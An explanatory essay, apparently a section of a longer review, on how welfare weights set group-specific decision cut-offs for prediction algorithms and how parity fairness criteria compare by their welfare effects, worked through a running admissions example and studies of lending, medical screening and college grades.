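The 2020 welfare function uses a weight for each group instead of a separate term for diversity. Rambachan and colleagues show that this leads to a very simple rule. Admitting someone adds ψ(g) × θ(g, w) to welfare, which is their group's weight times their expected outcome. The planner therefore ranks everyone by that product and admits people from the top until the places run out. If τ is the product for the last person admitted, a person gets a place when

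θ(g, w) ≥ τ / ψ(g)

Each group's cut-off is the same number, τ, divided by the group's weight. Doubling one group's weight relative to another's halves its cut-off relative to the other's. If more people tie with the same product than there are places left, the planner admits only some of them, for example by drawing lots.

The table shows this rule applied to the running example, with a weight of 1 on group A and 1.5 on group B. Each row represents ten people.

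| Group and chance of success | Chance × weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B, 0.75 | 1.125 | Admit |
| B, 0.65 | 0.975 | Admit |
| A, 0.90 | 0.900 | Admit |
| B, 0.55 | 0.825 | Admit |
| A, 0.80 | 0.800 | Admit |
| A, 0.70 | 0.700 | Reject |
| B, 0.45 | 0.675 | Reject |
| A, 0.60 | 0.600 | Reject |
| B, 0.35 | 0.525 | Reject |
| A, 0.50 | 0.500 | Reject |

This is the split of 20 and 30 places from the earlier comparison of rules. Here τ is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.8 for group A and 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53, for group B. Nobody in group B has a chance between 0.53 and 0.55, so in practice its cut-off is 0.55.

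The plan produces 1.5 fewer expected successes than equal weights would. But once the planner counts each success in group B as 1.5, the total rises from 45 to 46.25. The estimates of people's chances are the same as when both groups had a weight of 1.

The derivation doesn't require the two groups to have similar characteristics or similar prospects. If the weights also depend on another variable in the data, such as income, so do the cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already shown that the best classifier satisfying certain parity criteria uses a separate cut-off for each group. Rambachan and colleagues reach the same kind of rule without imposing any such criterion.

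Groups can also have separate cut-offs for reasons unrelated to disadvantage. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) gives the example of colorectal cancer screening, where recommendations imply a higher cut-off at ages 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75.

The 2018 and 2020 welfare functions can lead to the same admissions. Suppose that γ adds a fixed bonus for each place that goes to group B. Any bonus between 0.15 and 0.35 of a success produces the 20 and 30 split in the table. The two functions can give different results when the programme becomes more or less selective. If group A's cut-off is 0.9, a weight of 1.5 puts group B's at 0.6, while a bonus of 0.2 puts it at 0.7. If group A's cut-off is 0.3, the weight puts group B's at 0.2 and the bonus puts it at 0.1. The weight therefore lowers group B's cut-off more than the bonus does in very selective programmes,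 but less in programmes that accept most people.

### What to do with biased data

Unlike the 2018 paper, the 2020 paper also allows the measured outcome to differ from the outcome of interest. Rambachan and colleagues model a planner who starts with beliefs about how the two outcomes are related and updates them using the training data. They then ask when she should ignore the data.

She should do so only if she believes that the measured outcome carries no information about the outcome of interest. This is a very demanding condition. Performance reviews would meet it if managers assigned ratings at random. But if a jealous manager gave the best workers the worst reviews, the planner could learn a lot by treating a bad review as a sign of good work. Reviews that are biased against one group are also useful, as long as the planner has some idea of the bias.

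With enough data, the planner can work in two steps. She first trains an algorithm to predict the measured outcome as accurately as possible, using group membership and every other characteristic. She then uses her beliefs about the measurement error to convert its predictions into estimates of the outcome of interest. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, her conclusions converge to those of one who updates all her beliefs at once.

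In the earlier example, records omit one in five of group B's successes. A planner who knows this divides each of the algorithm's estimates for group B by 0.8 to recover the true chances. She can do this only if she knows who belongs to group B, so hiding group membership would prevent the correction.

With equal weights, she will choose the right 50 people as long as her estimate of the share of group B's successes missing from the records is between about 14% and 37%, so she doesn't need to know the exact share. She can't learn the true share from more data of the same kind, because the records contain only the successes that somebody recorded. She needs outside evidence, such as a follow-up survey of people with no recorded success.

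A planner who believes that the records omit a third of group B's successes will multiply its estimates by 1.5. A planner who trusts the records but gives group B a weight of 1.5 will do the same, and both will admit the same people. The first planner has made a factual claim that evidence could refute, and the second has made a value judgement. Anyone reviewing their decisions can tell the two apart only if planners state their beliefs and weights separately.

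### The college admissions test

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the case against hiding race from algorithms using the National Education Longitudinal Study, which followed a nationally representative sample of Americans who were in eighth grade in 1988. They looked at Black and white students who went on to four-year colleges, and used information from before college to predict who would get low grades there (a grade point average below 2.75). Some of their algorithms used race and others did not. They then simulated admitting classes with different shares of Black students.

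At every share of Black students, the class chosen with the race-aware algorithm had fewer students with low grades. A college could therefore use that algorithm to get better grades from an equally diverse class, or to admit more Black students without getting worse grades. In the paper's summary, quoted in Phenomenal World's *Visible Constraint*, the researchers report that hiding race made outcomes less fair across many estimation methods, objectives and definitions of fairness.

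The same school record can predict different things for Black and white students. Suppose every applicant starts with a 0.5 chance of good college grades. For white applicants, high test scores add 0.2 and strong school grades add 0.1. For Black applicants, these amounts are swapped, so an applicant with only high test scores has a chance of 0.6 and one with only strong school grades has a chance of 0.7.

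Suppose an algorithm isn't given race and learns from a sample that is 90% white, with the same mix of records in each group. It will estimate those two chances as 0.69 and 0.61, which puts the two Black applicants in the wrong order. Lowering the cut-off for Black applicants doesn't help, because the college will still admit the weaker one first.

Using race in the algorithm doesn't automatically help Black applicants, though. If Black students tend to get lower college grades than white students with the same school record, a race-aware algorithm will lower its predictions of their grades, and a college with a single cut-off may then admit fewer of them. To improve both diversity and grades, the college also has to set separate cut-offs, which discrimination law may not allow.

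The test also used data on people who had enrolled in college, whereas an admissions office chooses among applicants, including many whom every college would reject. School records may relate differently to college grades for those applicants. A college that wants more from its students than good grades would need to repeat the test with another outcome.

### When the ranking within a group is wrong

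Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that their equity irrelevance results are "limited by their assumptions". The swapping proof, for instance, is useful only if the predictions rank the members of each group by the outcome the planner cares about. Lowering every prediction in a group by the same proportion preserves that ranking, but an error that varies within the group can change it. In the care-management study, a lower cut-off for Black patients would have enrolled more of them, but patients with high bills would still have ranked ahead of sicker patients with low ones.

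The order can also be wrong if the algorithm predicts risk accurately but the planner wants to know who would benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a programme that selected unemployed people by how long a model predicted they would stay on benefits. The model was better than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the programme. Changing the cut-offs would have changed how many people in each group got help without directing it to those who would benefit most.

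Equity irrelevance still holds if θ stands for the gain from a place. But that gain is much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a place. Some planners may also prefer to rank people by risk because they think the worst off have the strongest claim to help.

Another assumption is that the training data are a random sample of the people the planner will judge. Rambachan and colleagues explicitly rule out data that depend on past discriminatory decisions, such as the bail records discussed earlier.

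When a planner's decisions produce the next round of data, the welfare weights can also affect later predictions. In the running example, a planner with equal weights admits nobody in group B below 0.65, so she never finds out how such people would do. A second planner, who gives group B a weight of 1.5, admits the ten people at 0.55 and can check that estimate against their results. The two planners would use the same prediction function if they had the same data, but after a year their data differ.

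### When data are scarce

A random sample will contain few members of a small minority group, so predictions for them will be less precise. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their result, because the planner can do no better on average than to use her best estimates. That is right if she has to take the data as given, but if she can buy more, her weights affect which data are worth buying.

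Suppose the algorithm can't tell the members of group B apart and assigns each of them the group's average chance of success, 0.55. With equal weights, the planner gives 40 places to group A and fills the other ten by lottery from group B. Expected successes fall by 2.5, from 38 to 35.5. With a weight of 1.5 on group B, she gives ten places to group A and 40 to group B by lottery. Expected weighted successes fall by 4.25, from 46.25 to 42. The planner who gives group B more weight would therefore pay more for data that help tell its members apart.

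In their work on language models, Ding and colleagues also found that collecting more data from a favoured group did not by itself make the trained model better at predicting that group's preferences.

### When people respond to the rule

Both derivations treat applicants' characteristics as fixed, but applicants will try to resemble the people who get places. Suppose the ten group A applicants at 0.6 can pay for coaching that raises their estimated chance to 0.72 without changing their true chance. With equal weights, they displace the ten group B applicants at 0.65. Group B's places fall from 20 to 10, and expected successes fall from 38 to 37.5.

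With a weight of 1.5 on group B, the coaching makes no difference, because 0.72 is still below group A's cut-off of 0.8. Suppose the planner could prevent the problem by removing the part of the application that coaching improves, but this would make predictions slightly less accurate overall. A planner with equal weights might remove it, while a planner with a weight of 1.5 would keep it. The planners' equity preferences would then affect the prediction function, so equity irrelevance would fail.

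*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports experiments in which people can change their characteristics by a limited amount to get a favourable decision. One of its measures appears to count a wrong favourable decision as eight times as bad as a correct one is good. On the Adult dataset, a classifier with ordinary training made about 2.5 correct favourable decisions for every wrong one after people had changed their characteristics, so its score was negative. Training that penalised wrong favourable decisions a thousand times as heavily as wrong unfavourable ones raised the ratio to about 80 and made the score positive.

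This shows that the penalties used in training can matter a lot when people respond. But every classifier in the experiment accepted people whose estimated probability was above 0.5. A planner following the derivation would have raised the cut-off for the ordinary classifier, and the experiment didn't test how well that would have worked.

### Whether welfare belongs in the learning itself

*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues that designers should build welfare into the learning objective. In one example, a school has money to help some students pass an exit exam. It trains an algorithm to predict who would benefit from the help and uses the predictions to select students. Rosenfeld and Xu object that the algorithm treats all errors alike, although errors about borderline students matter most to the decision. The algorithm also doesn't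 account for how much passing would improve each student's life, and some of the selected students may turn the help down.

The proposed framework has three levels. At the lowest level, the designer distributes only accuracy, giving more weight to accurate predictions for people who benefit more from them. The middle level adds decisions about limited resources, such as jobs or loans. The highest level adds people's own choices, such as whether to apply and whether to accept an offer.

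At the middle level, Rosenfeld and Xu's approach doesn't conflict with equity irrelevance if the designer wants to maximise welfare, the algorithm can learn the true chances, and people don't respond to the rule. Both sides want the whole system to maximise welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu would write down a welfare objective and look for the prediction function that leads to the best decisions. Accurate predictions with the right cut-offs are one solution, so the weights can go into the cut-offs without any loss.

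The two approaches do conflict at the lowest level, where people use the predictions themselves. Equity irrelevance assumes that a prediction affects welfare only through the planner's later decision. If a website estimates house prices for its users, the planner makes no later decision, so there is no cut-off to adjust. When the algorithm can't be equally accurate for everyone, its designer has to choose whose estimates to improve, and welfare weights matter for that choice.

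*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) uses an auction to find out how much people value accurate predictions, then trains a classifier to maximise the average benefit. People pay only during training, so later users benefit without paying. But a rich person may bid more than a poor person who needs accuracy more. A planner who cared about that would have to weight the bids.

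Rosenfeld and Xu also call it reasonable for economists to add welfare considerations after the learning is finished, but they doubt that this will be enough. One of their reasons is that fair machine learning arose because people saw a need to put social aims into the learning objective. The fact that researchers chose to do this doesn't show that they had to. Another reason is that fairness constraints can fail when their effects build up over time or when people respond strategically. Mullainathan and his co-authors would agree, since they oppose putting such constraints into training. Rosenfeld and Xu's case is strongest where people respond to the rule, as the coaching example shows.

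### Evidence on putting weights into training

Even when a designer could put the weights in either place, the choice can affect the quality of the predictions. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared methods for making error rates more equal between groups, using thousands of model evaluations on several datasets. Taking the most accurate predictor and adjusting its decisions afterwards matched or beat every other method they were able to test, at every trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. They traced earlier contrary claims to comparisons between methods that started from different underlying models or allowed different gaps in error rates. Their study used a parity criterion rather than a welfare function, but it supports the claim that designers can adjust for fairness after training and do at least as well as with other methods.

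Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that putting weights into training can give worse results even when judged by those weights. In one test, detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, they weighted a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. They trained one version of the model with these weights and another without them, then adjusted the second version's predictions to reflect the weights. The second version had the lower weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training. They found the same pattern in their other test, a standard image classification task.

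Their explanation is that training does two jobs. It teaches the model to tell cases apart, and it teaches it what to report about each case. The weights improve the reports but weaken the incentive to tell cases apart. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is q is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A model trained with weights gives a patient with a 10% chance a score of about 92%, and a patient with a 50% chance a score of 99%. These scores are so close that the model gains little from learning to separate the two patients. A model trained without weights reports 10% and 50%, and a doctor can then apply the 1% cut-off that the costs imply.

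*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans 2026) gives conditions under which training without weights is always at least as good as training with them. The outcome must be yes or no, the weights must reduce the reward for learning finer distinctions, and it must be possible to rank the two trained models by how informative they are. Suppose ordinary training sorts people into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 50%, while weighted training, which learns less, sorts them into groups with risks of 25% and 35%. If the right cut-off is 40%, the decision maker can act on the 50% group after ordinary training but has no reason to act on anyone after weighted training, and no later adjustment can recover the lost distinction.

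Ordinary training also makes it easier to change the weights. If an elected body raises group B's weight from 1.2 to 1.3, a planner with plain estimates only has to calculate new cut-offs, while a planner who trained the old weight into the algorithm may have to retrain it.

Gans shows that the condition about finer distinctions can fail when either training weight is above 1, as with weights of 99 and 1, so designers have to check that it holds. His result assumes that the decision maker relies on the prediction alone. If she uses other information too, the condition generally has to hold separately for people with each value of that information. A planner with group-specific cut-offs uses each person's group, so she would have to check the condition within each group.

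Gans also notes that building preferences into training can be better when people find probabilities hard to use. He cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated risk estimates from an AI system but often overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. A less informative tool that already reflects how harmful each kind of error is may lead to better decisions if it saves its users enough effort. But a designer could often get the same benefit by training the model without preference weights and having the software apply the cut-offs before showing a recommendation.

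## Judging parity criteria by their effect on welfare

A planner who derives cut-offs from a welfare function will usually violate most of the parity criteria, and someone who favours one of those criteria may reject the planner's rule for that reason. The planner can also use the welfare function to evaluate the criterion, by working out what each group gains or loses when a decision maker has to satisfy it.

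### What each criterion does in the running example

For each criterion, the table shows the plan that meets it and fills all 50 places with the most expected successes. Fractions of a place represent lotteries. The last column counts each success in group B as 1.5 successes.

| Plan | Places for A and B | Successes in A and B | Total successes | Score with B's weight at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
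| Most successes | 30 and 20 | 24.0 and 14.0 | 38.00 | 45.00 |
| Demographic parity | 25 and 25 | 20.5 and 16.75 | 37.25 | 45.63 |
| Equal opportunity | 25.6 and 24.4 | 20.9 and 16.4 | 37.34 | 45.55 |
| Equalized odds | 25.9 and 24.1 | 20.7 and 16.25 | 36.93 | 45.06 |
| Predictive parity | 40 and 10 | 30.0 and 7.5 | 37.50 | 41.25 |
| Best plan with B's weight at 1.5 | 20 and 30 | 17.0 and 19.5 | 36.50 | 46.25 |

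Demographic parity moves five places from applicants with a 0.7 chance of success to applicants with a 0.55 chance, which reduces the expected number of successes by 0.75. A planner who counts every success equally sees no benefit in this and would give group B fewer places. A planner who gives group B a weight of 1.5 prefers parity to the plan with the most successes, but would go further and give group B 30 places.

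Equal opportunity gives places to about 60% of the people in each group who would succeed. Before rounding to whole places, this split also maximises the product of the two groups' successes, but only by coincidence. The product is highest when the groups' successes are in the same ratio as the last admitted people's chances of success, whereas equal opportunity requires them to be in the same ratio as the groups' overall success rates. Both ratios are 0.7 to 0.55 here because the last person admitted in each group happens to have that group's average chance.

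Equalized odds is harder to satisfy. The estimates separate likely successes from likely failures slightly better in group A than in group B, so the planner can match both rates only by choosing less well in group A than she could. She has to give about 2.3 of group A's places to people with a 0.5 chance of success instead of people with a 0.7 chance. If she kept the same number of places for each group but admitted people in order of their chance of success, group A would gain 0.45 successes and group B would lose nothing. Counting each group as one party, the equalized odds plan is therefore Pareto dominated, which means that another plan makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

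Predictive parity requires the same success rate among the people admitted from each group. The 40 and 10 split achieves this at 75%, but it halves group B's places and lowers total successes, so nobody who wants more successes and more places for group B would choose it. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reports the same result in a model of college admissions. Every policy that meets predictive parity in that model is dominated by another policy when both are judged by the number of graduates and the number of minority students admitted.

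### A case where parity removes the value of the algorithm

In the running example, the criteria change the total by about one success. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu construct a case where the criteria do much more damage. A hospital must decide whom to treat. Half of its patients are in group 1, where most need treatment, and half are in group 0, where most don't. The algorithm's only input is the patient's group. Each patient gets a benefit of 1 from the right decision, which may be no treatment, and 0 from the wrong one.

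Suppose 90% of group 1 needs treatment and 90% of group 0 does not, although the argument works for any share above half. A planner who maximises welfare treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. This plan is right for 90% of each group, so the groups do equally well, and even a planner who hates inequality between them has no reason to change it. Yet it fails equalized odds as badly as possible, because everyone who needs treatment in group 1 gets it and nobody who needs it in group 0 does.

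Because the algorithm sees only the group, the hospital can satisfy equalized odds only by treating the same share, q, of both groups. The shares who get the right decision are then:

Group 1: 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

Group 0: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)

If the hospital treats both groups at the same rate, the shares of patients it decides correctly for in each group always add up to 1. On average, it is therefore correct for half of its patients, the same as if it tossed a coin. If it treats everyone, it is correct for 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. A planner who values each group's result by its square root would consider that no better than being correct for 40% of both groups. The more she dislikes inequality between the groups, the worse she would consider treating everyone. Allowing some difference between the groups' treatment rates doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the rates in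 her preferred plan differ by 100 percentage points.

Liang and Lu then compare two designers. One maximises some measure of accuracy while satisfying demographic parity, equalized odds or either half of equalized odds. The other maximises a welfare function of the type described earlier, in which a first draw decides a person's group. Liang and Lu prove that, for any measure of accuracy and any welfare function of this type, there is some population for which the designers choose different rules. The designers may still agree about many other populations. If 90% of both groups needed treatment, for example, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy equalized odds.

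The proof assumes that some people are better off with one decision and others with the opposite one. This is true of medical treatment, but not of a place on a programme that never harms anyone. If such places were unlimited, the planner would admit everybody and satisfy every criterion in the theorem. In the running example, the conflict arises because there are only 50 places. The hospital example also depends on the algorithm's limited information. With a perfect diagnostic test, the hospital could treat exactly the people who need treatment, which would satisfy equalized odds but still fail demographic parity.

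Liang and Lu conclude that supporters of parity criteria can't justify them by appealing to a choice behind the veil of ignorance, and need a different argument. They don't claim that the criteria are misguided.

### Equal rates when nothing is scarce

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues looked for the same conflict in medical data. They used a national survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. With the 1.5% cut-off discussed earlier, doctors would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, and these unequal rates fail demographic parity.

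Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the risk cut-off from 1.5% to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would miss a worthwhile test, and white patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would get one that isn't worthwhile. Nobody would gain, because testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested.

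Requiring equal false positive rates leads to the same problem. Among people without diabetes, doctors using the 1.5% cut-off would test 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans. Economists call the cause inframarginality. Whether a cut-off is right depends on the people close to it, but a selection rate or an error rate also counts everyone far above it. A group with more high-risk members will have a higher rate even when doctors apply the same standard to every patient.

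Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximises welfare satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates exactly. "Almost every" is used in a technical sense. Exceptions exist, but a slight change in the distributions is enough to break the exact equality. Some lawmakers have wanted exact equality, as in a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

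The theorem doesn't measure how much people lose, and in the diabetes example they lose little. Equalizing the rates changes the decision for about 6% of each group. If 1.5% is the right cut-off, an Asian patient with a 2.2% risk who misses the test loses, on average, a little under half the cost of one test, and everyone else affected loses less. No gain offsets this loss, but someone with another reason for wanting equal rates might accept it.

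### Rules that leave every group worse off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also studied the harder case, where places are scarce and people disagree about the goal. They simulated a million college applicants competing for 250,000 places. One racial group had received fewer educational opportunities and so had lower average test scores. The hypothetical admissions committee wanted both a better-prepared class and more students from that group, but its members disagreed about how much of one to give up for the other.

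The researchers tested five causal fairness criteria. One, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each racial group would have graduated if admitted. Another, path-specific fairness, requires that an applicant's chance of admission not depend on how race affected their education and, through it, their test score. Every policy that satisfied any of the five criteria was Pareto dominated. The college could have admitted a better-prepared class with more students from the disadvantaged group, so every member of the committee would have preferred a different policy.

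Under path-specific fairness, the college had to hold a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. The criterion requires the highest chance of admission held by any applicant to equal the average chance among all the people that applicant might have been in the other racial group. The average can equal the highest chance only if all of those people have that chance too. If the applicant could have ended up with any test score, the average covers everyone in the other group, and repeating the argument from that group covers the applicant's own. The college can avoid a lottery if a change of race would move everyone's score by the same number of points, because it can then use a separate cut-off for each group, set that many points apart.

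*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that this result doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. Under mild assumptions about the applicants, every policy that meets these causal criteria is Pareto dominated. In the paper's admissions example, some of those policies led to fewer graduates and less diversity than a policy that simply maximised the number of graduates.

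The admissions result covers causal fairness criteria, so it isn't evidence against demographic parity or equal opportunity when places are scarce. In the running example, neither the demographic parity plan nor the equal opportunity plan is dominated. When each group has 25 places, the planner can't raise one group's successes without lowering the other's.

Hu and Chen found another way parity can hurt both groups. Designers rarely demand exact parity. Instead, they set a tolerance, the largest gap between groups they will allow, and many people assume a smaller tolerance is better for the disadvantaged group. Hu and Chen studied a standard classifier that draws a straight boundary through the data and gives a favourable label to everyone on one side. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who got that label.

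Reducing the tolerance moves the classifier's decision boundary. At first this may change nobody's label, so neither group gains and the classifier does worse by its designer's measure. Eventually someone's label changes. If that person loses the favourable label, their group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the designer is worse off too. Hu and Chen prove that this can happen, so a designer who always prefers the smaller tolerance will sometimes choose a Pareto-dominated policy.

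They then traced the effect on women and men in the Adult dataset, a collection of census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. The constraint made no difference at tolerances above about 0.175. Below that, each group's welfare rose and fell irregularly as the tolerance shrank. At some tolerances, both groups received fewer favourable labels than under a looser constraint.

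Hu and Chen's result shows that a stricter constraint isn't always better, but it doesn't show that having a constraint is usually worse than having none. The result also depends on the number of favourable labels being able to change. If a programme has to fill 50 places, the two groups can't both lose places. Hu and Chen also treat every favourable label as an equal benefit, even one that leads to a loan the person can't repay.

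### Equal lending and later credit scores

That last assumption matters in lending, where a favourable decision can do harm. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied how a group's credit scores change after a bank adopts a parity criterion in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Their co-author Moritz Hardt had helped propose the equal opportunity criterion two years earlier.

They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850, together with records of who later went at least 90 days without paying a debt. They compared black and white borrowers and set their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. In their simulation, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds:

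75 × p > 150 × (1 − p), so p > 2/3

The bank is more cautious. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. So if it considers only profit, it lends only to people whose scores it expects to rise.

Demographic parity, by contrast, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Refusing good white applicants is expensive because there are so many of them, so the bank meets the requirement mainly by lending to more black applicants, including many with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. In the simulation, the black group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent to fewer people overall, and demographic parity no longer lowered the group's average.

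Equal opportunity didn't lower the black group's average score in either simulation. With the lower cost of default, it changed the average by about as much as pure profit-seeking did. But Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also backfire by reducing the number of loans to the disadvantaged group. This happens when a profit-seeking bank lends to a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but to a larger share of its members who would repay. To equalise the share of would-be repayers who get loans, the bank has to lend less to the disadvantaged group.

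The scores in the study were real, but the researchers chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and the bank could lend to many more people before the average fell. The simulation also leaves out the value of what borrowers did with the money and any effect of a refusal on their scores. So it shows that equal lending rates can harm a group under plausible conditions, but not that they did harm black borrowers.

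Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative that resembles Mullainathan's approach. The bank would choose the lending rule that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. It would lend more to the group than a profit-seeking bank does, but would not make loans that are likely to hurt the borrowers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the bank can predict well enough how loans affect people.

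### When a welfare function recommends parity

Parity can also maximize a welfare function, as Chen and colleagues show for alpha fairness. In their model, members of the disadvantaged group start out worse off, and people in both groups differ in how much they would gain from selection. Demographic parity, which selects the same share of each group, is the best policy when the last person selected from each group adds the same amount to welfare. The last person selected from the disadvantaged group may gain less, but alpha fairness gives that gain more weight because the person started with less. At one level of α, the smaller gain and the greater weight can cancel out.

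Suppose an employer can interview 60% of candidates, and those from the disadvantaged group are somewhat less likely to benefit. Parity is then best at α = 0.833. At any higher value, the planner interviews a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other. Since α = 1, the sum of logarithms, is a common choice, Chen and colleagues conclude that parity often requires only a modest degree of fairness. Parity requires an even lower α when some disadvantaged people would gain more than anyone else, as with talented students from poor families, because a planner maximising a plain sum would already favour them.

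Parity is harder to justify when selection can hurt people. In the earlier mortgage example, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off if selected. As the lender makes more loans, equal approval rates can be justified only at increasingly high values of α, and once it approves more than two-thirds of all applicants, they can't be justified at any α. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, too, parity did harm at the higher level of lending.

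Chen and colleagues' results for equal opportunity, which they call equalized odds, depend on how many people the planner can select. They assume that qualified people gain more than unqualified people in the same group and that the planner selects the qualified people first.

| Number selected | What equal opportunity requires |
|---|---|
| Fewer than the number of qualified people | The same share of qualified people from each group, usually at a lower α than demographic parity |
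| Equal to the number of qualified people | Exactly the qualified people, which leaves no room to favour a disadvantaged group |
| Well above the number of qualified people | Almost nothing, because the planner usually selects every qualified person anyway |

The running example fits the first row. If the planner applies alpha fairness to the two groups' totals, equal opportunity is best at α = 1 and demographic parity is best at about α = 1.2. But the assumption that the planner can identify the qualified people is very strong. Because of it, Chen and colleagues say that predictive parity nearly always holds when places are scarce, since almost everyone selected is qualified. The planner in the running example has only probabilities, and if she admits people in order, predictive parity fails under every plan that gives group B 20 places or more.

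### Parity as a rule people can agree on

The welfare approach needs an outcome and a set of weights, and people may never agree on them, so someone might defend parity as a way to decide without that agreement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that a criterion can't settle a dispute well if it leads to a policy that everyone involved dislikes. Their reply succeeds against the five causal criteria they tested, but not against demographic parity in the running example.

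Suppose one member of an admissions committee gives group B a weight of 1 and another gives it 1.5. The first wants the 30 and 20 split, which is 1.25 weighted successes short of the best plan under the second member's weight. The second wants 20 and 30, which is 1.5 short under the first member's weight. An equal split is a reasonable compromise because it is only 0.75 short for the first and 0.625 short for the second. Other splits near the middle would do about as well, but 25 each is easier to agree on because it requires no calculation.

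Demographic parity is also easy to check, because an outsider needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. Checking a welfare-maximising rule requires estimates of everyone's gain, and checking equal opportunity requires a guess about how rejected people would have done.

This defence works only if people first agree on a criterion. But the criteria conflict, and in the running example they give group B anywhere from 10 to 25 places. A committee that can't agree on a weight may have the same argument about which criterion to adopt.

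*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) shows how to use a criterion without accepting a dominated policy. The planner first discards every policy that another policy beats for one group without hurting the other. She then picks the remaining policy with the least unfairness by her chosen measure. She doesn't have to state a welfare weight, because the measure of unfairness determines how much each group counts. In the running example, a planner who measures unfairness by the gap in selection rates would give each group 25 places. One who prefers equalized odds would have to accept a small gap in error rates, because closing it completely would mean admitting weaker applicants from group A, which would benefit no one.

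### Parity as a guard against biased estimates

Demographic parity also has the advantage of using only the ranking within each group. In the earlier example where the records omit one in five of group B's successes, a planner who trusts them gives group B 10 places and gets 37.5 true successes. Demographic parity gives group B 25 places whatever the records show, and the total is 37.25 as long as they rank its members correctly. This is slightly lower, but parity is the better plan if a success in group B counts at least 3% more than one in group A.

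The protection matters more when the bias is larger. If the records omitted half of group B's successes, the planner would give all 50 places to group A and get only 35 true successes, while demographic parity would still produce 37.25. Equal opportunity would give the same protection here. The missing records would halve the recorded successes both among group B's selected members and in the whole group, so the share of the group's recorded successes who are selected would stay the same.

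Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about lending. If a bank underestimates the credit scores of a disadvantaged group, it lends to too few people in that group, with or without a demographic parity requirement. The requirement can then do more good before it leads to loans that hurt people. Liu and colleagues say that anyone arguing for a parity criterion should consider the possibility of such errors.

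But demographic parity prevents only some errors. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the care-management study and 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified for extra help. The biased algorithm therefore already selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients, so a demographic parity check would have found no shortfall. Enforcing equal rates would have cut Black patients' share of those selected to about 12%, whereas selecting by illness would have raised it to 46.5%. Equal selection rates work well when groups have similar needs, but in this study Black patients were sicker.

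A planner who knows roughly how large the bias is can do better by correcting the estimates directly than by imposing parity. Parity is more useful to a planner who suspects a bias but can't measure it. That planner has to weigh the harm of ignoring a real bias against the harm of treating a real difference between the groups as an error.

### Parity as a value in itself

Some people may want equal treatment of groups even when it makes nobody better off. Hu and Chen accept that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. Chen and colleagues suggest that demographic parity may express a wish to make up for past discrimination, while equal opportunity is easier to defend to people who care mainly about qualifications.

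Liang and Lu show how to include such a value in the same formula as welfare. The designer maximises

φ(average benefit) − h

where h measures how unfair the decisions are and is zero when both groups face exactly the same pattern of decisions and outcomes. If h is infinite whenever a criterion fails, the formula describes someone who will accept any loss to satisfy it. With a different choice of h, it becomes the ordinary welfare function with a dislike of inequality between groups. Between these extremes are designers who care about parity but have a limit on what they will give up for it.

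Suppose h in the running example depends only on the gap between the groups' numbers of places. Moving one place from group A to group B narrows the gap by two and reduces successes by 0.15. A planner who thinks that narrowing is worth more than 0.15 successes will move five places and then stop because the gap is zero, so equal numbers are her single best plan. A planner with a fixed welfare weight on group B has no such reason to stop at equality.

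If parity is part of the formula, its supporters must also say how many successes they would give up for it. If the next applicants in group B had a 0.2 chance of success instead of 0.55, each move would lose 0.5 successes. Some people who favour parity in the first case would give it up when the loss is this large. Anyone who would keep parity whatever the loss must also accept the outcome in Liang and Lu's hospital example, where equalized odds means making the wrong decision for half of the patients.

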